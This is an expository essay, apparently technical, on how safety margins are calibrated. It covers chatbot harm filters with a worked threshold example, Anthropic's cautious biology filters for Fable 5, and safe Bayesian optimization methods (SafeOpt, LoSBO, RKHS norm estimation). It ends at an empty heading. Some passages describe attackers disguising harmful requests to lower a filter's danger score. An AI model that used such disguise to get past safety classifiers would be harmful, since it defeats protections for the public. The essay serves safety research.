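# Safety margins that can only be calibrated with deployment data

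## What a safety margin is and why setting one can be circular

A safety margin is the distance between what a system is allowed to do and the point at which its operators expect harm. For example, a bridge that fails at 100 tonnes and has a legal limit of 60 has a margin of 40 tonnes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) discusses additive margins like this one alongside multiplicative safety factors (about 1.7 for the bridge), and looks for equivalents of both in learned systems. The term is imprecise even in nuclear safety. An OECD text on nuclear plants calls it "a fuzzy term" that generally means a "distance" that allows for what the designers do not know.

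Many methods for making AI systems safe also include a safety margin, and the proofs behind these methods hold only if the margin is the right size. The right size often depends on facts that appear only once people use the system. Developers then seem to have to deploy the system before they can make it safe to deploy.

### A filter with one setting

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold. The company is willing to let 2% of harmful requests through. Its staff write 1,000 harmful requests as a test, and 980 of them score 70 or more. On that evidence, 70 is the highest threshold the company can use, because with a higher one it should expect more than 2% of harmful requests to get through. If it sets the threshold at 55 instead, it has a safety margin of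 15 points.

It might want that margin because real attackers do not write like the company's staff. Say they disguise their requests, and the disguise takes 15 points off every score. With invented figures, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Margin (points below 70) | Harmful requests missed per 1,000, test wording | Harmful requests missed per 1,000, disguised wording | Harmless requests blocked per 10,000 |
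| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0 | 20 | 180 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 45 | 200 |
| 55 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 350 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 1,500 |
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

At a threshold of 70, the filter passes its test but misses 18% of harmful requests once deployed. At 55, it meets the 2% target even when harmful requests are disguised, but it blocks seven times as many harmless requests as at 70.

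The threshold here is the *conservatism parameter*, the number in a method that sets the size of the safety margin. Here a lower threshold is more cautious, although in many methods a higher number is more cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the term for λ, the weight on a penalty an AI agent receives for straying from a default action. If λ is too low, the agent takes unsafe actions, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. *Calibration* means choosing the conservatism parameter from data so that the actual rate of harm meets a stated target, called the *risk tolerance* and written α. In the example α is 2%, a value the company chooses rather than estimates.

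A *conditional guarantee* is a proved safety claim that holds only if a stated assumption about the world is true. For the filter, the guarantee would be that if disguise takes off at most 15 points, a threshold of 55 lets through at most 2% of harmful requests. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write the guarantees for AI agents in this form, as contracts that each pair an assumption about the environment with a property that the safety layer delivers with a stated probability when the assumption is true.

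Moving the threshold can't lower both error rates at once. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies filters of this type for agents that send email and move money. If the stream of requests doesn't react to the filter, then for each rate of missed harms there is a lowest rate of wrongly blocked requests that any rule using the same information can achieve. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. So a more cautious threshold blocks more harmless requests unless the company finds a more informative score.

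### The argument in four premises

The circular argument runs as follows.

1. The guarantee holds only if the margin is at least a certain size.
2. That size depends on facts about deployment.
3. Only deployment reveals those facts.
4. Deploying without the guarantee is unacceptable.

The filter's margin has to be at least 15 points. That figure depends on how attackers write, and attackers have no reason to disguise anything until a filter blocks them. If all four premises are true, the company has no acceptable first step. A company that guessed 20 points would be safe, but it would have no grounds for saying so before launch. The fourth premise therefore has to mean that deploying without good grounds for the guarantee is unacceptable, because otherwise a lucky guess would count as a solution.

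People in different fields have run into the same problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call it a "cyclic dependency" because only deployment at scale can settle how safe the cars are, but the uncertainty is too large to justify that deployment. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), working in machine learning, write in *Conformal Policy Control* that a caution setting must come from either data or assumptions. Collecting the data may mean running an unsafe system, and the assumptions are only as good as the practitioner's understanding of the environment, which may be poor.

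The third of the four premises depends most on empirical evidence, and it is stronger than it first looks. Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous test campaign for a self-driving car, with 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked by 10 million miles of real driving. If a kind of event occurs independently and on average once every 100 million miles, the recorded data has a 37% chance of containing no instance of it, and the road test has a 90% chance. If there were 50 kinds of event that rare, about 18 would be absent from the recordings, yet a fleet would meet one of the 50 every 2 million miles on average.

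More data of the same sort would help there, but it may not help with the filter. Ray shows that when blocking changes what comes next, records made without the filter may not determine its error rates, no matter how many there are. For example, the company could study ten years of logs from an unfiltered chatbot and learn nothing about disguise.

The second premise now appears in regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The first and third concern what happens after the assessment. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate"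 but gives no figure for it.

The fourth paper, *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020), deals with protective equipment that everyone hopes will never be needed. Real catastrophes would be the most informative test of this equipment, but nobody wants one to happen for the sake of the data.

### What it takes to deny a premise

The argument is valid, so any method that escapes it has to reject a premise, and each rejection has a cost.

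A developer can reject the first premise by accepting a weaker guarantee that does not require the margin to be right at the start. The company could launch with any threshold, lower it after each harmful request that gets through, and promise only that the average rate of harm will fall to its target. Overman and Bayati's method works this way. It needs no assumption about how situations arise, but it needs a *safe baseline*, an action already known or assumed to be acceptably safe, which the agent falls back on when λ is high enough.

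Rejecting the second premise means finding a margin that is safe in every case. For the filter, a threshold of 0 is such a margin. Ray points out that a statistical certificate for a filter may be obtainable only by blocking everything, and calls that result vacuous. A less extreme margin can still be useful. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set cautious filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a launch with almost all biology queries blocked, and uses the term "safety margin" for the band of requests that the filter blocked even though they were very likely benign. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the reporter typed "What is protein?" and got the weaker substitute model. Anthropic's reason was that waiting for better filters would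 have delayed users' access to the model by weeks or months. The approach also relies on the fallback being harmless. A weaker model's answer about protein is fine, but a hospital triage system would not be safe if it refused every patient.

Prior knowledge and stand-in data are the reply to the third premise. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who work on robots that learn by trial, say that without prior knowledge safety is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any behaviour as safe. They let the knowledge come from old data or a simulator, and require a number B that bounds how far the real robot departs from that model. This mostly shifts the difficulty to finding B, which is itself a fact about the real robot, so it is worthwhile when B is easier to know than the original margin. Prinster and colleagues have a neater version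 for systems that replace an older, safe one. The developer uses the old system's records as calibration data and can compute exactly how differently the new system will choose its actions. This requires the rest of the world to stay as it was, which it doesn't if attackers respond to a new filter.

That leaves the fourth premise, which a developer can reject by keeping early deployment small enough that its risk is tolerable. Koopman and Wagner propose to launch when the *expected* level of safety is acceptable, even though the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes, and then to shrink the error bars with reports from the road, including near misses. Small pilots fit this plan. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related formal method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a staged release limits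 the early risk while each stretch of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next. How well this works depends on how bad a single failure can be. If the chatbot's first thousand users send ten harmful requests, at most ten harmful answers get out. That is tolerable if the harm is a rude poem. But if one answer could help someone make a weapon, a small release limits the number of chances for this to happen, not how much harm it would do.

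### Neighbouring problems that are not circular

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases that come up in use. The disguised requests are an example, but many other kinds of shift don't make calibration circular. If slang drifts and the scores drift with it, the company can label a fresh sample every month and recalibrate, with a few extra misses in the meantime. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes this kind of routine upkeep, treating deployment as the stage where engineers can finally check the conditions behind their earlier claims. Those claims do not all lapse at launch, but "none of them is self-renewing".

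Setting a safety margin for distribution shift becomes circular when the developer must know the size of the shift in advance. In *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026), for example, a robustness margin covers any deployment whose statistics lie within a stated distance of the calibration data. Unlabelled scores from the new setting can show that the actual distance is at least some amount, but never that it is small enough for the margin to cover.

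Tuning for performance is different because errors do little harm. A company that starts with a low threshold and raises it to annoy fewer people can proceed by trial and error as long as it stays on the safe side. Anthropic did something close to this in August 2026, when a retrained filter with rewritten rules cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This kind of tuning also gets more feedback, because people complain when a filter blocks them, while someone who has received dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet.

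No amount of deployment data can settle the risk tolerance, α, either. *AnySafe* (2025) tests a safety filter on a robot that sweeps objects across a surface. With the same calibration dataset, α = 0.01 gives a filter that intervenes earlier, and stays further from the failure region, than α = 0.1 does. The data determine the margin only after someone has chosen α. Whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable is a value judgement, and people who bear the risk may answer differently from people who sell the product. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European code leaves this choice to developers but makes them commit to it in advance, so that they cannot loosen the standard when a launch is near.

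### Three kinds of promise

How circular it is to set a safety margin depends on what the developer wants to promise. Let ℓₜ be 1 if a harmful answer gets through on day *t* and 0 if none does.

A *no-harm guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ℓₜ is 0. SafeOpt, a method that searches for good settings of a machine while avoiding dangerous ones, provides this kind of guarantee. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the user already knows how sharply the danger can vary from one setting to the next. Their own method doesn't require this knowledge, but it allows a violation rate that the user can make small but not zero.

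An *expected-harm guarantee* bounds the expected harm on the next case, E[ℓₙ₊₁] ≤ α, after calibration on *n* earlier ones. It usually rests on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. The expectation also averages over the random choice of calibration sample, as *Reference-Tail Trust* stresses for its own bound. Suppose ten companies calibrate on ten different samples, and nine have a harm rate of 0.5% while the tenth has 5.5%. The average is 1%, which is consistent with a guarantee at α = 1%, but the tenth company can't tell from the guarantee that its own rate is higher.

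A *long-run guarantee* bounds only the average over many days and puts no limit on any particular day. In the version that Overman and Bayati use, the average after *t* days, (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ)/*t*, may exceed α for a while, but any excess must shrink to zero as *t* grows.

Suppose the filter runs for 1,000 days with α = 1%, and each day has an independent 1% chance of a harmful answer. The long-run guarantee holds, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 days without harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, far below what a 95% no-harm guarantee requires. To reach 95%, the company would have to cut the daily chance of harm to roughly 1 in 19,500, almost 200 times lower.

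The failures can also come at a worse time than that. Suppose the threshold starts much too high, and a harmful answer gets through on each of the first ten days. By then the company has lowered the threshold enough that no more get through. The average is 100% on day 10 and 1% on day 1,000, and it keeps falling. This filter also satisfies the long-run guarantee, even though all its failures came at the start, when the company knew least about how people would use the system.

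## Safe Bayesian optimization and its unknown smoothness bound

A doctor adjusting a brain stimulator has to find a current that relieves each patient's symptoms well without causing pain, and can only learn how a current feels to the patient by applying it. *Safe Bayesian optimization* is a family of methods for searches like this. They aim to find the best setting in few trials without ever trying one that falls below an agreed level of safety. Engineers mostly use them to tune the controllers of robots and other machines, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) also mentions automated deep brain stimulation.

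Let x be the setting, f(x) the score it achieves, and h the lowest acceptable score. The doctor doesn't know f. Each trial gives a measurement y = f(x) + noise, and f(x) must be at least h on every trial, including the first. SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods (Sui et al., 2015), guarantees this if the user supplies a bound B on how sharply f can vary. B sets the size of the safety margin, but it is a property of f, the unknown function that the trials are meant to explore.

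### Predicting a setting nobody has tried

SafeOpt predicts scores using *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every setting, tried or not. The method starts from a *kernel* k(x, x′), which measures how similar two settings are. One common kernel is exp(−|x − x′|). If x is in milliamps, a current has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.37 to a current 1 mA away. The more similar two settings are, the more a score at one affects the prediction at the other.

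After t trials, the best guess μ and the standard deviation σ at a setting x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) lists the similarities between x and the t tried settings, Kₜ is the table of similarities among the tried settings, y lists the measurements, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed variance of the noise.

Suppose the threshold h is 0, and the doctor has tried only 1 mA and measured a comfort score of 2 without noise. For a current d milliamps away from 1 mA, the formulas give a best guess of 2e⁻ᵈ and a standard deviation of √(1 − e⁻²ᵈ). At 2 mA, the best guess is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.93.

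The measurements appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ. If the patient had reported a score of 20, σ would be the same. So σ reflects where the doctor has looked, and it contains no information about whether this patient's response is gentle or jagged. That information has to come in through a multiplier β, which turns σ into an interval around the best guess:

μₜ(x) ± β σₜ(x)

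β is the conservatism parameter in SafeOpt. A textbook would suggest β = 2, which covers about 95% of cases at a single point if f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt needs more than that. Its interval has to contain f at every setting and after every trial, all at once. The patient's response is also a fixed fact, not a random draw, so the only chance involved is in the measurement noise.

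### The norm and the formula for β

Each kernel has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the rest are limits of such sums. The *RKHS norm* ‖g‖ is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

That definition gives little feel for what the norm measures, but for the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on the range from −1 to 1 there is a more readable version:

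‖f‖² = ½ [ f(−1)² + f(1)² + ∫ f(x)² dx + ∫ f′(x)² dx ]

The norm is large if the function takes large values or has steep slopes. The wave sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5, and a wave with half as many cycles has a norm of 2.3. The norm also depends on the kernel, so a value such as 10 has no meaning until the user has fixed one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of sin(2πx) as 4.5 under this kernel, and as 21.2 and 64.7 under two smoother kernels from the same family.

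If ‖f‖ is at most B, the interval is valid everywhere and at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where R describes how widely the noise is spread. Say the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. After one trial, the second term is 3.7 for δ = 0.01 and 4.8 for δ = 0.0001. A hundredfold gain in confidence therefore widens the interval about as much as raising B by 1. The user chooses δ, and engineers can often measure the noise. That leaves B.

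### How SafeOpt picks a trial

1. The user supplies an initial safe set S₀ of settings that are already known to be safe. This is SafeOpt's safe baseline, and it can be a single setting.
2. SafeOpt computes the interval for every setting, from a lower limit ℓ(x) to an upper limit u(x). It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so the limits never loosen.
3. It expands the safe set. The user has also supplied a slope bound L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set has ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them. Some popular later versions leave out L and admit any setting whose own lower limit is at least h.
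4. It lists the safe settings worth trying. Some might be the best one, because their upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit. Others lie near the edge, where a good result could make new settings safe to try.
5. It tries the listed setting with the widest interval, updates the regression with the result, and goes back to step 2.

If the interval is valid and x is in the safe set, f(x) is at least ℓ(x). Then f(x′) is at least ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h, so every setting that joins the set is safe. The choice in steps 4 and 5 affects how quickly the search succeeds but not safety.

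### When B is wrong

Before 2024, as far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested this practice on artificial functions, whose norm they could set exactly. In a first experiment, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each, and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it missed part of the function for 27% of the datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible with that average, so for many functions the interval must have either held nearly always or failed nearly always.

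They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function. With β = 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. No run did when they computed β from the formula with the true norm, a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt. When they used the formula with a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100.

Later papers on the norm start from this result, and it needs one qualification. The two unsafe counts match the rates that the paper's summary lists as the worst among 100 functions, and the averages are much lower:

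| How β was set | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting rises above the threshold, divided by the largest possible rise. The second row shows how a wrong norm could pass testing. With a norm four times too small, an average of 0.86% of runs across all 100 functions were unsafe. This is below the 1% target, so an engineer who checked only that average would approve the norm. But each patient has one response curve, and the risk is 13% for a patient whose curve resembles the worst function.

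The engineer can't fix this by adjusting β until the accidents stop, because those accidents are what SafeOpt is supposed to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues point out that finding a good constant by trial and error is part of the procedure, so the procedure as a whole is not safe even if SafeOpt then runs without incident.

B is also not the only number that can be wrong. Kernels have a *length scale*, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In a further test, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the right norm but a length scale four times too long, and about a tenth of the runs were unsafe. (They report 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be an error, since an average can't exceed the maximum.)

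An obvious response is to choose an enormous B. The stimulator shows why this fails. Take the version of SafeOpt that admits any setting whose own lower limit is at least h. Without noise β is simply B, and a current at distance d from 1 mA counts as safe if 2e⁻ᵈ ≥ B√(1 − e⁻²ᵈ). Solving for d gives a largest permitted move of ½ ln(1 + 4/B²):

| Assumed B | Largest first move from 1 mA |
| --- | --- |
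| 2.5 | 0.247 mA |
| 5 | 0.074 mA |
| 10 | 0.020 mA |
| 20 | 0.005 mA |

Each doubling of B cuts the move by a factor of three to four. If the dial moves in steps of 0.05 mA, a doctor who assumes B = 10 can never leave the starting current. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a norm bound five times the true value leaves no setting that the algorithm may sample.

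Noise is a second obstacle, and it also affects the original SafeOpt. After one measurement with a noise level of 0.1, σ at the tried setting is still about 0.1. With B = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 24, so the confidence interval extends 2.4 points below the starting score. A measured score of 2 is then too low to certify any new setting as safe. The doctor could repeat the measurement to narrow the interval, but trials are limited, and Fiedler and colleagues allowed only 20 per run in their main comparisons.

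Using even the true norm can be too cautious, as in the 30% of runs that never started. One reason is that the norm covers the whole range of settings, including the dangerous part. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state settles down, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. A score that measures distance from rest therefore changes abruptly at the edge of the safe region. This makes the norm large, which forces small steps even where the function changes slowly.

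### Why trials cannot supply B

The doctor can't get an upper bound on the norm of f from measurements of f, however many there are, even without noise. The argument requires the kernel to be *strictly positive definite*, which means that αᵀKα is positive whenever K is the similarity table for distinct settings and the weights α are not all zero. The kernel exp(−|x − x′|) has this property, and so do most kernels in common use.

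Suppose the doctor has tried n different currents x₁, …, xₙ and recorded the exact scores y₁, …, yₙ. For any untried current x* and any number c, some function in the kernel's space fits all n scores and equals c at x*.

To construct it, we add x* to the list as setting n + 1 and let K⁺ be the similarity table for all n + 1 settings. Since K⁺ is positive definite, exactly one list of weights α solves K⁺α = (y₁, …, yₙ, c). Let g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), summing over all n + 1 settings. The value of g at the j-th setting is the j-th entry of K⁺α, which is the required score. The function g is a finite weighted sum of kernel functions, so it belongs to the space and has finite norm.

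The norm of g also has a simple form. Let s be the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the n scores. Then

‖g‖² = ‖s‖² + (c − s(x*))² / σ²(x*)

where σ is the noise-free standard deviation from the regression. The data fix the first term. The second grows without limit as c moves away from s(x*). So whatever B the doctor proposes, some function agrees with every measurement and has a norm larger than B.

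For example, a function with a norm of 4.5 passes exactly through the one measurement, a score of 2 at 1 mA, and falls to −3 at 2 mA. The measurement is equally compatible with assuming B = 4, which rules that function out, and assuming B = 5, which requires the doctor to guard against it.

SafeOpt works when B is right because the same equation then limits how far f(x*) can be from s(x*). If ‖f‖ is at most B, the two differ by at most σ(x*)√(B² − ‖s‖²).

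Exact data give a lower bound on the norm of f, which must be at least the norm of s. In the example ‖s‖ is 2, so any B below 2 is wrong. Trials can therefore show that a margin is too small but never that it is large enough. (*Reference-Tail Trust* has the same one-sided problem with its distance between datasets.) The third premise of the circular argument, that only deployment reveals the right margin, is too optimistic here, because no finite number of trials reveals it and trying every current would mean applying the harmful ones.

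The bound then has to come from prior knowledge, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to get it from there either. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These descriptions help with intuition, but an engineer can't use any of them to turn knowledge of a machine into a number. Perhaps this is partly because few other methods need the number, since the theory of many kernel methods assumes only that the norm is finite. Being unable to estimate the norm also undermines the advice to pick a conservative value, because users can't tell which values are conservative.

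### Replacing the norm with a slope

Two kinds of method do without B. SAFE-BOCP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accepts a violation rate above zero. Fiedler and colleagues instead keep the no-harm guarantee and change what it depends on. Their method is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, after the mathematician's term for a function with a bounded slope. It uses the slope bound L that the original SafeOpt already required, plus a number E that no measurement error ever exceeds. After measuring y at setting x, LoSBO adds to the safe set every x′ with

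y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

We can prove by induction that every setting LoSBO tries is safe. The settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. Suppose all the settings in the set so far are safe, and x′ joins because of a measurement y = f(x) + ε. The slope bound gives f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′). Since f(x) = y − ε and ε is at most E, the right-hand side is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h. So x′ is safe too.

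The safety proof doesn't use the kernel, β or any probability. LoSBO still uses Gaussian process regression to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad prediction can only waste trials. Users can therefore set β to 2, or change it partway through a run, without affecting safety. In the simulations, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, 0.018% of its runs never started, and its final performance was 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt in the table. There is no proof that it explores well in general, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails on some unusual functions, though they didn't find one.

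LoSBO's noise assumption is stricter than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt's formula allows for normally distributed noise, which has no maximum, whereas a single error larger than E can break LoSBO's guarantee. A patient's report of comfort has no obvious maximum error. Even a safe setting just above the threshold can produce a reading below it, which may lead an operator to trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid such false alarms, though this makes the steps smaller.

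The larger question is how to obtain L. In the simulations, Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the function itself, by measuring the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. That is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it shows only that LoSBO is safe when L is right, which the proof had already established. A doctor has no such grid, and can't estimate L by trying a few currents first because, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, those trials would already have to be safe. As with norms, even a finite set of exact scores gives only a lower bound on L, because f could fall more steeply between the tried settings than the scores show.

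LoSBO's advantage is that people can discuss its bound, L, in practical terms. L has units, such as comfort points per milliamp, so a neurologist with a hundred earlier patients might be able to defend an estimate of it, whereas they would have no comparable basis for judging an RKHS norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable.

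Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate. Their example of the cliff supports them. If the score collapses just beyond the edge of the safe region, L has to be large enough to cover the collapse. With a measured score of 2 and E = 0.2, a slope of 5 points per milliamp allows a move of 0.36 mA, while a slope of 50 allows only 0.036 mA, less than one step of the dial. LoSBO is therefore a real improvement for machines whose physics limits how steeply the score can fall, but it helps much less where there may be a cliff of unknown steepness.

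### Estimating the norm anyway

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it during the run. The data can't bound it, so they have to add an assumption, which they state openly.

Before each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of at least several hundred copies of the kernel. The measurements fix some of the weights, and the algorithm draws the rest at random between −1 and 1. It calculates each function's norm exactly, discards some of the largest norms as outliers, and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only make the estimate more cautious, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

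The key assumption is that the norms of the true function and the simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the true norm is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. With the paper's settings, the algorithm may discard just under 80 of the largest norms, so the true norm exceeds B with a probability of about 8%. The theorem uses 10% to allow for an unlucky set of simulations. Combined with δ = 0.01, this gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that every trial in the run is safe, and this bound itself holds with 99% confidence. It is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99% guarantee when B is known, although users can choose stricter settings.

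Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to "nature's probability space", and that by generating random functions they "impose a prior on *f*". In effect, they replace a guarantee for any fixed function with a Bayesian one about functions that resemble the simulated ones. They reply that SafeOpt's B is also a prior restriction, and a cruder one because it doesn't change with the data. Their own procedure allows norms of up to 500 and adapts as measurements come in.

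The reply is partly fair. A user who can't name a norm may still be able to judge whether simulated curves look plausible. But the user now has to choose the number of kernel copies and the range of the weights, and these choices take the place of B. If real response curves have a rare cliff that the simulations seldom produce, the estimate will be too low. The theorem also relies on the estimate never rising from one trial to the next, so later trials can't correct an estimate that starts too low.

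On 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice, while the theorem allows about 20 such failures. But those functions were random sums of kernel copies, so the test only covers cases where the assumption is roughly true. In simulated robot tasks, the method stayed safe, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm repeatedly broke the safety limit, which in one task meant crashing a lunar lander. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm, the method ran 30 safe trials and improved the controller.

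Some of the success comes from also estimating norms within small boxes around the tried settings. The cliff is usually in the unsafe region, so the function tends to be gentler inside these boxes, and the algorithm uses the local norms to take larger steps. This addresses SafeOpt's excessive caution, which occurs even with the true norm, but it also requires the assumption about simulated functions to hold in every box.

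Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (May 2026) have a better-founded estimate for a different situation. Their method samples the function on finer and finer grids and computes the smallest norm consistent with the samples on each grid. These norms rise towards the true one. If the function is somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's space requires, the remaining gap provably shrinks at least as fast as some power of the grid spacing. The method fits a curve of that form to the computed norms and takes the value at which the curve levels out as its estimate. A second version is meant to give an upper bound on the norm instead of a best estimate.

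The results are very accurate. For sin(2πx) under the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the true norm is 4.49880, the estimate is 4.49859 and the intended upper bound is 4.49873, which is 0.00007 too low. Wenzel and colleagues state that the second version always gave an upper bound, but this case is an exception among the 16 where the true norm is known. The error would hardly matter in practice, though it shows that the bound is an extrapolation, as it must be given the proof about finite data. Wenzel and colleagues also call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" on a finite number of points.

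The method also assumes noise-free measurements and safe access to the whole range. The tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. A doctor would have to apply hundreds of currents, including painful ones. The paper's own application avoids this problem because it approximates an existing controller for a chemical reactor, and a computer can calculate that controller's output for any situation without running the reactor. In that application, a check of the estimate at 10,000 grid points found no violations. The method therefore deals with the unknown norm in cases where sampling is already safe, and extending it to noisy or restricted sampling is future work.

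A third approach drops the norm. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a procedure that generates random functions, and assume the true function is another draw from it. The algorithm generates many functions that fit the data, and its interval at each setting runs from the lowest simulated value to the highest. The functions can have sudden jumps, which the usual kernels handle badly. A newer theory keeps the computation manageable. In one example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 simulated functions, while with the newer one the algorithm ended with 674 after generating 1,877 in all.

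This has the advantage of making the prior explicit, but the guarantee then depends entirely on that prior. After each trial, the algorithm adjusts its random functions to fit the new data, and the paper notes that the adjusted functions generally don't follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. A user could therefore choose exactly the right prior at the start and still violate the assumption after the first measurement. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong prior to future work.

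The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. It applies to each trial separately, and under the paper's settings each trial is safe with at least 90% probability. If 20 trials each had an independent 10% chance of failure, all 20 would be safe only 12% of the time. In the experiment on a real pendulum, all 20 trials were safe, which is better than the guarantee requires.

### What engineers do

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review 110 studies in which researchers used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, with or without a safety requirement. They report that most practical applications of safe optimization still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They accept that this often voids the guarantee but say it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That seems right for a quadrotor in a laboratory,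 where a failure breaks a propeller and the researchers can try again with a larger β, but a constant β is harder to defend when the method is used on a patient.

The review also describes problems with kernel settings outside simulations. A team tuning an autonomous racing car reported safety violations caused by incorrect Gaussian process settings. Many groups now fix these settings in advance so they can't drift during the run, but Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function. They call finding a slope bound for LoSBO "not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. At least one group has used LoSBO's approach on a real engineering problem, tuning the controller that steers a car along its path.

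Newer theory often still assumes that B is known. Vignola and colleagues use it to bound the RKHS norm of the gap between their prior model and the real robot. Their algorithm checks each plan against a set of randomly generated models of the robot, and the number of models that the proof requires grows exponentially with B². For a system with a single state variable, raising B from 3 to 6 multiplies that number by more than 700,000. A generous B therefore quickly becomes impractical here too, because of the computation it requires. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer models are enough in practice. Like SafeOpt with β = 2, their working system may well be safe, but the proof doesn't cover it.

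## Conformal calibration before deployment

SafeOpt's safety depends on the user's guess about an unknown function, and no data can show that the guess is cautious enough. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, requires no such guess. It uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on the next case, however the cases are distributed and however poor the model that scores them. The guarantee holds only if the next case comes from the same source as the past ones.

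### The rank argument

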